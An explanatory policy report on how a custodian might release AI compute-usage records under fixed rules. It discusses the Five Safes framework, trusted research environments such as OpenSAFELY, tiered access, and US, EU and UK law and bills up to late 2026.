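# Rules for releasing compute records held by a custodian: the Five Safes, trusted research environments and tiered access

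## What are compute records, and who might be allowed to see them?

Compute records are data on which customers use AI computing hardware, how many chips they use, for how many hours, where, and for what type of work. The companies that run the hardware already collect most of this data, largely for billing. Governments are interested in it because developers of the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, so knowing where that power goes shows who could build such a system. Competitors, thieves and hostile states could also learn a good deal from the records. Because the records are both useful to governments and sensitive, one proposal is that a custodian, the body that holds them, should release them only under rules written in advance.

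Statistical offices and health researchers already let outsiders work with confidential data, and rules for releasing compute records can borrow their three main tools. The Five Safes is a framework that describes data access through controls on projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Trusted research environments are secure computer systems where approved users analyse data without taking the records away. Tiered access means offering the same data at several levels of detail, each with its own conditions. How well these tools suit compute records depends on what the records contain, who wants them and what a release could damage.

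### Terms

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is the computation in which a model learns from a large dataset. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish FLOP from FLOPS, the number of these operations that hardware performs each second. A group of linked computers rated at 10^20 FLOPS would take about 28 hours to perform 10^25 FLOP at full speed, though real machines run well below their rated speed.

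A compute provider is a firm that provides computing resources for developing or running AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, prefer the term to "cloud company" because it also covers firms, such as Meta, that mostly provide computing for their own use. A company that is both the provider and the AI developer has custody of the records of its own activity.

A release is any act that lets someone outside the custodian see records or results drawn from them. Publishing a national total and sharing a copy of a customer's file are both releases. A release trigger is a condition, set in writing beforehand, that permits or requires a specified release once it is met. For example, a trigger might require the custodian to give the AI regulator a customer's name and total use, and nothing else, if that customer uses more than a stated number of FLOP within ninety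 days.

### What providers already record

To support a proposal that governments use compute providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, Heim and colleagues compiled an inventory of these data from conversations with providers and from the privacy policies of large and small firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. The inventory describes the industry in early 2024. In the table, a node is a single computer in a data centre and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

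| Kind of record | Examples | What an analyst can learn | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, access times | Who the customer is | Yes | Yes, they can fake much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Type and number of chips requested, hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
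| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Whether the work looks like training, and roughly how much there was | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level data | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | The same, in finer detail | Some did | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level data | Code, training data, model settings | What the customer built, and from what | No, providers typically cannot inspect it | Does not arise while providers cannot see it |

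The billing row is the most dependable because it is harder to falsify than an address. A customer cannot easily rent ten thousand chips and be billed for a hundred. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that providers charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. A custodian could therefore apply a trigger based on quantity without looking at anyone's code.

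But billing data give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. The same chips over the same month could have gone into one very large training run, a dozen small ones, or answering questions from a model's users. To tell these apart, an analyst needs the cluster-level and node-level data. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to be recognisable by their tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of communication between nodes, and little traffic to the internet. Six commercial providers they interviewed said they often gathered such data already, to tune their services.

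A trigger based on the type of work is less reliable than one based on the amount of compute, because workloads can be misclassified. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from a computing centre at MIT, that distinguished AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They are rightly cautious about this result, because the researchers behind such studies had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A 5% error rate also matters more when the workloads sought are rare. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large workloads, of which ten are training runs that a regulator wants to know about. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, the regulator receives about fifty false alarms along with nine or ten true ones, and each false alarm exposes an innocent customer's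 business.

The other weakness is that a customer can split work among several providers, so each sees only a modest bill, much as money launderers break a large transfer into small ones to stay under a bank's reporting threshold. Only someone who can combine records across providers would notice, which is one reason to want a common custodian.

Providers already share customer and usage records with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit, with vendors for marketing, and with governments that make an enforceable request. What they share, and with whom, depends on their privacy policies and ordinary law. A custodian's rules would replace or add to that arrangement.

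### Who would want them, and what could go wrong

The possible recipients differ mainly in whether they need names. An AI regulator would want to know whether a particular developer had carried out a training run above a legal threshold, and whether the developer had reported it truthfully. It would seldom need more than the developer's identity, the total compute used and the date. An export-control agency would want to know who ultimately owns the customer, where the parent company has its headquarters, and how much computing capacity the customer can access. A security agency would want the widest range of data, including payment details, login locations and access times, either to investigate an incident or to look for a hostile actor before one occurs. Heim and colleagues count attribution after an incident among the main uses of keeping compute records.

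Others could do most of their work without names. A statistical office would want totals by region, industry and period. Researchers would want more detail, such as usage by type of organisation, to study what Heim and colleagues call the compute divide, the gap between those who can afford large-scale AI and those who cannot. Journalists and the public have an interest in the environmental cost of data centres and, increasingly, in how fast AI companies are advancing.

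The most obvious harm from releasing compute records is the exposure of trade secrets. A rival who learned that a developer had rented 30,000 chips for ninety days could estimate the cost and approximate scale of the model being built, and perhaps its release date. Release could also harm customers' privacy, since provider files can include identity documents, bank details, and the locations and devices of individual employees. Heim and colleagues warn that some of the technical metadata could also expose details of the data a customer is processing.

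The third harm is physical and digital attack. Records that tie an important training run to a particular building show a saboteur or spy which building to target. Heim and colleagues judge that ordinary industry security is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, even when provider and customer both follow best practice. A custodian that pooled everyone's records would be a more attractive target than any one provider. Removing names gives limited protection because there are few customers at this scale, and someone who knows the industry may recognise a firm from its chip count alone.

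### Three ways to hold them

In the simplest arrangement, the provider keeps its own records until someone with authority asks for them. Heim and colleagues sketch a version in which regulators could get high-level utilisation figures on request, while the detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. This arrangement shares very little data, but someone still has to judge when enforcement requires the detailed records, and an official must know which provider to ask. A developer that owns its data centres would also be answering questions about itself.

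Under a reporting duty, the provider sends specified records to government without waiting for a request. Egan and Heim propose this for customers that match "high-risk" profiles set by the government, modeled on banks' know-your-customer checks. Reporting is quicker than requesting records, and it lets an agency combine figures from several providers. However, the agency holds the data from then on, and officials can collect more of it by widening the profile.

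In the remaining arrangement, a third party that neither sells computing power nor enforces the law holds the records. Providers deposit records with this custodian, which releases only what its rules allow, and only to the recipients they name. This is attractive because recipients cannot browse the records, and the custodian has no customers to protect or legal case to build. Whether it works depends on how tightly the rules are drafted and whether outsiders can tell if the custodian follows them. The arrangement also adds another place where the records can leak.

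### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. It also started work on rules that would require compute providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

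In the European Union, the duty to report falls on the model's developer rather than the compute provider. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, whichever comes first. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can update the threshold without full approval by Parliament. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data once they are no longer needed. It also lets them exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU who have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Article 78 is a kind of release rule for what companies disclose to officials under the Act, but it does not create a standing record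 of who uses computing power.

American policy has since returned to the subject through export controls, which for years did not cover rented computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns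 their customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, added up across data centres that work as one. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the 2022 generation, rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 such chips, far below the tens of thousands in a leading training cluster. The rule works mainly through licences, but an operator cannot comply without knowing each large customer's ultimate parent and how many chips that customer can access. Those are compute records, and the operator now has a legal reason to keep them in good order. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

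Several bills would go further. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a November bill on yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three broader federal proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal AI centre make companies follow limits on the inputs to frontier models. Compute is the most measurable of those inputs, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce such a limit without usage records. Most of the bill's measures would take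 effect only after 18 months.

The most direct proposal is a California bill. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* dates it to 7 December 2026 and describes monthly public reports, open to independent verification, in which large developers would show how they divide computing power between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Because anyone could read these reports, the categories would have to be broad enough to protect trade secrets.

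It is unclear whether a third-party custodian of compute records operates anywhere. Neither the 2023 order nor the EU AI Act set one up, and the published accounts of the 2026 rule and bills don't describe one. The most similar bodies are the independent verification organisations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, but they would evaluate models, not keep records of who used the hardware.

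## What do the Five Safes control, and can they serve as rules?

People who want to share confidential data today are likely to start with the Five Safes, and a custodian of compute records could use it almost unchanged to plan access for researchers. The framework is less suited to deciding when a regulator or security agency receives a named company's file. It lists what a data holder can control but leaves open how much control is enough.

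### Origins

Felix Ritchie devised the framework in 2002 and 2003 for the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), which wanted to let academics analyse confidential records in a secure remote laboratory. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which governed the office's business data, allowed that data to be used only to produce tables about the economy. Ritchie and Green (2020), in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, recall that lawful access required a complex legal structure, which excluded PhD students, among others. The framework was therefore developed partly around records about firms, so it suits compute records better than its later fame in health research suggests.

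The proposal put to the ONS board at the start of 2003 had four dimensions: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. None covered the data, because the proposal described a single laboratory that held detailed records. By 2008 the ONS had added safe data so that the scheme could describe everything it released, including files anyone can download. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, date the name "Five Safes" to the early 2010s, after a suggestion from New Zealand. Until then people had called it the ONS security model.

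Statistical offices in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway now describe their research centres in terms of the Five Safes. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 sets up formal accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs.

### Five questions, asked separately and then together

Each dimension corresponds to a question the data holder has to answer. The hypothetical examples concern an economist who wants to study who can afford large-scale AI.

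| Dimension | Question | Example with compute records |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The study has a public benefit and a plan for deleting working files |
| Safe people | How far can the custodian trust the users? | The economist has passed a course on confidential data |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent unauthorised use? | The economist works on the custodian's server and cannot download anything |
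| Safe data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Codes replace customers' names, but chip-hours remain |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? | Staff check that no published average gives away one firm's usage |

*The 'Five Safes'* (Ritchie, 2017) groups projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical ones. Ritchie advises planners to settle the managerial controls first and then remove only as much detail from the data as those controls require. Statistical agencies used to start with anonymisation. Ritchie's order suits compute records because removing names from them gives little protection.

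Green and Ritchie call the method for answering the questions "joint-but-several". The planner should judge a project's purpose alone, assuming that the organisation can find suitable people and build a suitable system. The system's designer likewise assumes that users will have had proper training. Ritchie rejects the answer most people give, which is that whether a project is appropriate depends on who will carry it out and where. Only after each question has its own answer does someone compare all five and test the assumptions, for example by asking whether the training still makes sense for the system as built. This stops a committee of lawyers, statisticians and IT staff from trying to settle everything at once.

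It also means that one problem can have several solutions. Some statisticians worried that researchers who submit analyses remotely could extract confidential facts from the results, and they proposed restricting the results. Ritchie thought the real risk was the researchers' conduct, and that controls on people might work better. The framework allows both solutions and does not determine which is right.

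The Five Safes framework also does not rank its dimensions. Ritchie and Tava (2020), in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, ask trainees to rank them as an exercise and have heard good arguments for putting each one first. Their view shifted towards putting projects first after a long public consultation in Australia, where most of the worries were about purpose. People wanted to know who decides what is in the public interest and what stops an agency from reusing data for something nobody approved, and compute records would raise both questions.

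### One dataset, three kinds of release

Green and Ritchie show how the dimensions work together by taking one dataset and setting out the controls for three ways of releasing it.

| Form of release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
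| Controlled use | High: application with human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff review every output | Minimal: only direct identifiers such as names removed |

With open data, the holder has no say over who uses the file or why, so all the protection has to be in the file. In the controlled facility, the holder needs to remove almost nothing from the data, because the other four dimensions provide most of the protection. The licensed download is a compromise in which the holder has some confidence in the users but expects mistakes, and blurs the data accordingly.

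For compute records, the licensed download looks like the weakest of the three. Nobody checks what a licensed user publishes, and because there are so few large customers, even a regional average might describe a single company. A custodian could publish very broad totals and run a controlled facility, but it might have little that is safe to offer between those two levels of access.

The table looks more exact than it is. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, rate similar forms of release but differ on open data. Green and Ritchie rate control over data as very high and control over outputs as none. Bailie and Gong rate control over data as low and control over outputs as very high, because they count a file given to the public as an output. A custodian would protect the file in the same way under either pair of ratings, so the difference is harmless in planning,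 but it would matter a good deal in a contract that required the custodian to keep "high" control over outputs.

### Why there are no numbers

Green and Ritchie describe the dimensions as scales rather than targets, so a release can have no control at all on some of them and still be acceptable overall. The framework's website, in *Using the Five Safes*, gives the example of trusted research environments, where the data can be very "unsafe", meaning highly detailed, because the other controls are strict. In the early 2010s some organisations took the word "safe" to mean that every dimension had to pass. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

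If the dimensions are scales, it is natural to want units. Green and Ritchie refuse to supply any, for five reasons.

The benefits of a project and the harm from a future breach are mostly unknowable, and there is no common unit for comparing the quality of a training course with that of a firewall.

The dimensions also affect one another. The chance that a user makes a mistake depends on the computer system, and the system's effectiveness depends on the user's training. A scoring system leaves out this dependence because it treats safe use as a function of separate quantities, *f*(people, setting). Green and Ritchie instead write *f*(people | setting, setting | people), where the bar means "given", but every value in that formula is unknown.

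The third reason is that risk changes in steps. Replacing a licensed download with a secure facility changes the kind of risk, so a smooth trade-off curve between the two would be inaccurate.

Fourth, even the most mathematical part of the field depends on judgement. Software can calculate to many decimal places the risk that someone will identify a person in a dataset, but the analyst must first choose what to assume about the attacker's motive, resources, prior knowledge and access to other data. These calculations cannot give the likelihood that an authorised user will sell market-sensitive information, which is probably the leak an AI company would fear most.

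Finally, training and monitoring change how people behave, so a risk estimate made beforehand may no longer be accurate once the system is running.

These are good reasons to distrust a total score, but not to avoid definite conditions, such as whether an applicant has completed the training or whether a customer's bill exceeds a stated number of chip-hours. A custodian can write such conditions into a rule, and an outsider can check them, without anyone claiming to have measured safety.

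### The criticism, and what survives the reply

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts make the fullest attack on the framework in *Not fit for Purpose* (2020). They object that it has no objective standard for what is safe, treats risk as fixed at the moment of approval, and gives no preference to strong technical protection over weak. They also reject the idea that strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another, and replace the usual image for it, a graphic equaliser (the sliders that balance the sound on a stereo), with a house of cards.

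Green and Ritchie reply that the critics attacked a straw man by reading "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard is possible. Ritchie is defending a framework he invented, and the reply is only partly fair. Culnane and colleagues do attack absolute safety, but they also consider the reading that Green and Ritchie prefer, in which safety is a point on a scale, and doubt that different organisations could apply such a scale consistently. Green and Ritchie don't really dispute this. They call the framework "an empty structure, by design" and regard its subjectivity as a strength. Both sides therefore agree that the framework sets no standard, but disagree about whether this matters. The lack of a standard need not matter for a planning aid, but it does for a rule that a company might challenge in court.

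The criticism that the Five Safes treat risk as static largely holds. The framework allows a data holder to reassess a release, and Green and Ritchie encourage users to treat each stage of processing as a separate problem, but it doesn't require reassessment. With compute records, a chip count that identifies nobody in January may point to one company in March, after that company announces the size of its new cluster. In health research, reports appeared in April 2026 that overseas commercial platforms were listing de-identified data from UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health information. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that review before access is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long as the data are in use.

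British institutions still use the Five Safes. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Its security measures follow the Five Safes, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, from HDR UK, the national health data institute, also supports the framework but says that two things it lacks, independent oversight and accreditation, are now necessary.

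The critics are half right about technical protection. Their preferred example is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a published result, which statisticians usually meet by adding random noise. They are right that the Five Safes would not steer a custodian towards it, or away from a weaker method that has already failed. Ritchie and Green think differential privacy is overrated and gives sensible results mainly for tables of counts without rare events. Bailie and Gong are more favourable, but point out that it covers only part of the data and outputs dimensions. The guarantee is the same for patients with a stigmatised disease as for a coffee shop's log of milk preferences, and it does not depend on who receives the result.

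Adding noise would not help a regulator who needs one developer's true total. Once a named record has left the custodian, its protection depends mostly on the recipient's conduct. In *Consultation Response*, a submission on Australia's draft data-sharing law, Culnane and Rubinstein (2020) warn that a dishonest recipient could use shared data to build an advertising model, delete the data, and leave no trace of the breach.

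Culnane and colleagues consider whether the other dimensions could compensate for a user who has had little vetting. A secure remote system would not, because the user can record the screen, and neither would a well-written project description, because the user wrote it. Green and Ritchie agree that the dimensions depend on one another, and criticise another statistician for assuming otherwise, but they do not propose a minimum for any of them. In *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, Humpherson, writing as head of the UK's statistics regulator, reports that senior ONS staff warn against treating the safes as separate minimum standards.

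That flexibility is sensible for ordinary research. With compute records, however, no public benefit from a project makes up for an untrustworthy user learning which building houses an important training run. A custodian of these records therefore needs fixed minimum standards as well as adjustable controls. Green and Ritchie mention one attempt to provide such standards, by Boniface and colleagues, who look for "red lines", or combinations that are never acceptable. One is unrestricted release of data that is not fully anonymised. Another is a project with no ethical basis, however good the other controls are.

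### Privacy as appropriate flow

Bailie and Gong try to avoid the dispute about measurement by giving the framework a different purpose. They read it as a special case of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its setting. A family doctor may properly send a diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would be a violation. Five parameters describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principles, which are the conditions attached to the flow, such as consent or a permitted use.

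A statistical release usually involves two flows of information. Detailed data go from the statistical office to a few approved people, and then results go from the office or those people to the public. Safe people covers the recipients of the first flow, and safe data covers the type of information in it. Safe outputs covers the type of information in the second flow. Safe projects and safe settings cover some of the transmission principles, which are the conditions under which information is passed on.

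Bailie and Gong's best argument for this reading is that committees already let a project's great public value justify weaker controls elsewhere, and often do so. This makes sense as a judgement about which information flows are appropriate, but not as a calculation of risk, because a study's value doesn't reduce the chance of a leak. The reading also suggests a way to gather evidence. Researchers on contextual integrity use interviews and surveys with short scenarios to find out which flows people accept, and a custodian could put such scenarios to compute providers and their customers before fixing its rules.

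The comparison is most useful for showing what the Five Safes leaves out. The framework has no element for the sender, because the organisation that releases the data is assessing itself. It treats "the public" as a single recipient, although a user might share findings only with a business group. It assumes that the organisation has legal powers and public legitimacy. It also does not cover how an office obtains records from somebody else.

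All these gaps matter for compute records. The custodian would get its records from providers, whose customers may never have agreed to the transfer. A regulator that received a file might pass it to a security agency, which might pass it to a foreign ally. Each transfer is a new flow with a new sender and recipient, and a Five Safes assessment of the original release would not cover any of them.

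### Rules and principles

Rules-based regulation specifies in advance what is and isn't allowed. Principles-based regulation sets goals, leaves the method to whoever does the work, and requires evidence that the method achieves the goals. Ritchie and Green illustrate the difference with tax. A rules-based regulator lists every deductible expense, and firms then look for loopholes while officials try to close them. A principles-based regulator allows deductions only for expenses related to the business, and has experts judge each return.

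The Five Safes can be specified with either rules or principles. For projects, a rule would list valid uses, while a principle would name the benefits applicants must demonstrate. For outputs, a rule might forbid any table cell based on fewer than a fixed number of records. Under a principle, that number would be a rule of thumb, and a researcher could appeal if the result is important and clearly reveals nothing confidential.

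Green and Ritchie favour principles over rules, backed by accreditation. They compare this approach to driving, where the main safeguard is that drivers must qualify for a licence and can lose it. They think principles adapt better to new technology, and that data law is full of terms nobody can define precisely. No statute unambiguously defines "anonymous", for instance, because whether data are anonymous depends on what else an attacker knows. They accept that principles may be less clear at first, that people may suspect uneven treatment, and that practitioners often want to know beforehand what will be allowed. They also concede that rules work best where the terms are unambiguous, and give Britain's ban on attempts to re-identify people in anonymised data as an example.

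By that test, a rule can use the quantity of compute, which is about as clear as a regulatory term can be and which providers can work out from their bills. The type of workload is much less clear, and a rule based on it would lead to the disputes over definition that Green and Ritchie predict.

The loophole problem applies here too, since customers can split a large job among several providers. A principle such as "release the record if the customer appears to be training a highly capable model" would be harder to evade, but it would leave the decision to the custodian, which fixing release conditions in advance is meant to prevent. Outsiders would also find it very hard to tell a justified release from a favour to the government. For named records, a clear rule with a known loophole seems better than a flexible principle, as long as someone can amend the rule openly when customers exploit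 the loophole.

Accreditation, by contrast, works better than a list for researchers, because their projects vary too much to list and they risk losing their accreditation if they break the rules. Accreditation does much less to restrain a security agency. Its staff have already passed stricter vetting than any university could arrange, and the worry is what the agency as a whole may do with the file.

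### What a regulator's trigger needs that the framework lacks

Green and Ritchie confine their account to research because they say operational uses present different challenges. Ritchie makes the same assumption, and notes that the emphasis among the controls shifts when an organisation uses the framework for operations. The restriction matters here because research normally ends in statistics, so staff can check the outputs and remove anything that points to an individual. A regulator investigating a training run wants the developer's name beside its compute total, which those staff would remove.

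To address a version of this problem in health research, the UK Health Data Research Alliance proposed a sixth dimension, "safe return", for findings that go back to the original data holder so that it can re-identify the patient and offer treatment. Green and Ritchie see this as just a wider class of output. But the patient stands to benefit, whereas a company whose record goes to a regulator may be fined.

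The framework also fits best with a preference for openness. Ritchie recommends combining it with a "default-open" attitude, in which sharing is the aim and confidentiality is a constraint on it. That attitude may suit public statistics, but a custodian holding the records of a few dozen rival companies would have trouble persuading them to accept it.

A Five Safes assessment begins when somebody applies for data, so it contains no event or threshold that would trigger a release by itself. It also has no decision rule stating which combination of answers leads to approval.

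For the rest, the OECD declaration on government access to personal data held by companies is a useful yardstick. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted it in December 2022. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, describes its seven principles as non-binding and as covering access for law enforcement and national security, the uses that Green and Ritchie leave out. The declaration concerns personal data, and much of a compute record is company data, but the headings are still relevant. The last column applies them to compute records.

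| OECD principle | Nearest part of the Five Safes | What a release trigger would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Safe projects, which includes whether the use is lawful | The specific law or contract that permits or requires the release |
| Legitimate aims | Safe projects | A closed list of purposes that says whether enforcement and intelligence are on it |
| Approvals | None beyond the data holder's own judgement | A named official or court that must agree, and the cases where no approval is necessary |
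| Data handling | Safe settings and safe data | The exact fields released, how long the recipient may keep them, and who else may receive them |
| Transparency | A vocabulary for explaining safeguards, with no duty to publish | A public count of releases by recipient and purpose |
| Oversight | None | A body independent of custodian and recipient, with power to inspect both |
| Redress | None | A way for the customer to learn of a release, challenge it and correct errors |

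The entry on transparency reflects how the UK regulator uses the framework. *Regulatory guidance* (2018), from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), recommends it as a tool for deciding on safeguards and communicating them. The duty to be open about those safeguards comes from the regulator's own guidance. A custodian outside the statistics system would have no such duty unless its founding rules created one.

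A custodian that served both researchers and regulators would also have to enforce the boundary between research and enforcement uses of its records. Culnane and Rubinstein noticed that the draft Australian law barred sharing for enforcement but allowed research on compliance in general. An agency could therefore use shared records to model what non-compliance looks like, then run the model on its own files to choose targets. Similarly, a researcher with access to compute records might publish a method for spotting customers who split their training runs, without naming anyone, and an export-control agency could then apply it. That may be a good outcome, but the custodian's rules should state in advance whether it counts as research or enforcement.

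## How does a trusted research environment enforce its conditions, and what happens when one is missing?

Software can enforce some of the conditions in a trusted research environment, such as a ban on downloading files. People have to enforce others, because software cannot easily detect whether the person at the keyboard is the one the custodian approved, or whether a file of "results" is a copy of the records. UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, ran such an environment without anyone checking what users took out of it, and in April 2026 its data was listed for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

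### One request, from application to closure

Suppose the economist studying who can afford large-scale AI applies to a custodian of compute records. The table shows how a typical environment would handle the request at each stage.

| Step | What happens | What software enforces | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The economist takes a course on confidential data and the employer signs an agreement | No account without a training record | Staff judge whether applicant and employer are genuine |
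| Project approval | A panel reads the proposal | Almost nothing | The panel decides whether the purpose is legitimate |
| Cut of the data | A data manager copies the columns and months the study needs, with codes in place of names | The project can open only that copy | The manager decides what the study needs |
| Isolated workspace | The economist logs in to a desktop on the custodian's server | Login checks, no internet, no downloading or copying out | The economist keeps the account private |
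| Analysis | The economist runs the statistics | A log of logins, commands and files | Someone reads the log, and the economist doesn't photograph the screen |
| Output check | The economist asks to take out three tables and a chart | Nothing leaves without approval | A checker decides whether the results reveal a customer |
| Publication | The paper appears | Nothing | Staff compare the paper with the approved purpose |
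| Closure | The project ends | The account closes, and the workspace goes into an archive or is gone | The economist has kept no private copy |

Before the economist logs in, nearly everything depends on judgement, and a generous decision then makes a later failure more serious. The June report of an Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026) includes an example. When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it gave each project a specific dataset to answer a question set beforehand. From 2016–17 it also gave out broader datasets for exploratory work. Exploration is often good science, but one misused account exposes far more when the project has a broad dataset.

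The login does not stop an approved user from lending an account to a colleague, because the server checks the account and cannot tell who is using it. A second login code makes a stolen password less useful, but the approved user can simply read the code out to the colleague.

Isolation has to work in both directions, so a careful custodian inspects what users bring in as well as what they take out. If the economist could upload a list of data centres with their sizes and opening dates, matching it to the coded records might reveal the names of several customers. Uploaded software could also contain a tool for disguising records as results.

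If the records have never left the server, staff can easily switch off a user's access. Once a user has downloaded a copy, the custodian can rely only on the user's promise to delete it and any right of audit in the contract.

### OpenSAFELY sends the code to the records

In most trusted research environments, users see the records on a screen, and Culnane and colleagues pointed out that they can record that screen. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English GP records, avoids this problem by not showing researchers individual records. A team from the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it with the companies that supply GPs' record systems in 2020 to study COVID-19.

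A researcher using OpenSAFELY first writes a program on an ordinary computer to define the patients and facts of interest, such as everyone over 70 with asthma and whether each was admitted to hospital. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data, invented rows with the same columns as the real ones, so the researcher can find mistakes in the program. The researcher then submits the program, which runs on the real records in the data centre that already holds them. Files with one row per patient stay there. Researchers can view only summary files, such as tables and charts, and only in a restricted area until output checkers approve them for release. Automatic limits, including a cap on the number of rows in a summary file, apply before the checkers' review.

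A public website lists every run against the real records, with the project, the person who started the run, the time and the version of the code. Researchers may keep the code private while a study is in progress but must eventually publish it.

Unlike a remote desktop, this design gives users no patient rows to photograph or copy out by hand, and an outsider using a researcher's password can't open any either. On a remote desktop, a user with access to compute records could scroll to a rival firm's entry and leave at most a line in a private log. Under OpenSAFELY's design, the same user would have to write a program to pick out that firm, run it under their own name, and leave the code for others to find. The public list also makes it harder to run fifty analyses and report only the one that worked.

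A determined user could still write code that disguises individual records as a summary table, which is one reason OpenSAFELY keeps human checkers. A small number of technical staff also need deeper access than researchers have. The public list helps only if someone reads it, and outsiders cannot tell from a website whether the operator has left anything off it.

This protection makes research less convenient because dummy data rarely reproduce the oddities of real records. A program that works on invented patient records can fail on real ones, and the researcher has to find out why without seeing the row that caused the failure. The approach works best for records with a stable, well-documented structure. Billing records for compute fit that description better than most medical notes, since a chip-hour means much the same thing in every row.

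However, a custodian of compute records would need to change the public log. A line of code that selects customers with more than 50,000 chips in a named county reveals what the researcher suspects, and perhaps that such a customer exists. If a regulator used the same system, a public entry could alert the company under investigation. Publishing entries after a delay would prevent most of these problems, as long as the rules set a fixed delay that the operator cannot extend case by case.

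### The output check

The environment's own staff usually check outputs, and they need to know enough statistics to understand what a researcher has produced. Many British environments have two people look at each request. The checkers look for table cells that describe only a few people or firms, and for totals that come mostly from one of them. They also compare new results with earlier ones, because subtracting one harmless table from another can reveal confidential information. For example, if one table gives total January usage for eleven customers and another gives the same total without a region that has only one customer, the difference is that customer's usage.

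The check delays research, often by days, and the delay grows when a researcher asks to take out hundreds of files just before a deadline. Checkers get tired, and they haven't done the analysis themselves. Staff at a good environment therefore ask researchers to explain each table, say how many records it is based on, and leave out working files they don't need.

Nearly 5,000 researchers used UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimated that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, or roughly one checker for every sixty active users. The estimate deserves some caution because UK Biobank used it to justify building an automated system instead, and because genetic studies produce unusually large files. A custodian of compute records might have a hundred research users at most. At UK Biobank's ratio it would need two checkers, so it would struggle to argue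 that manual checking was unaffordable.

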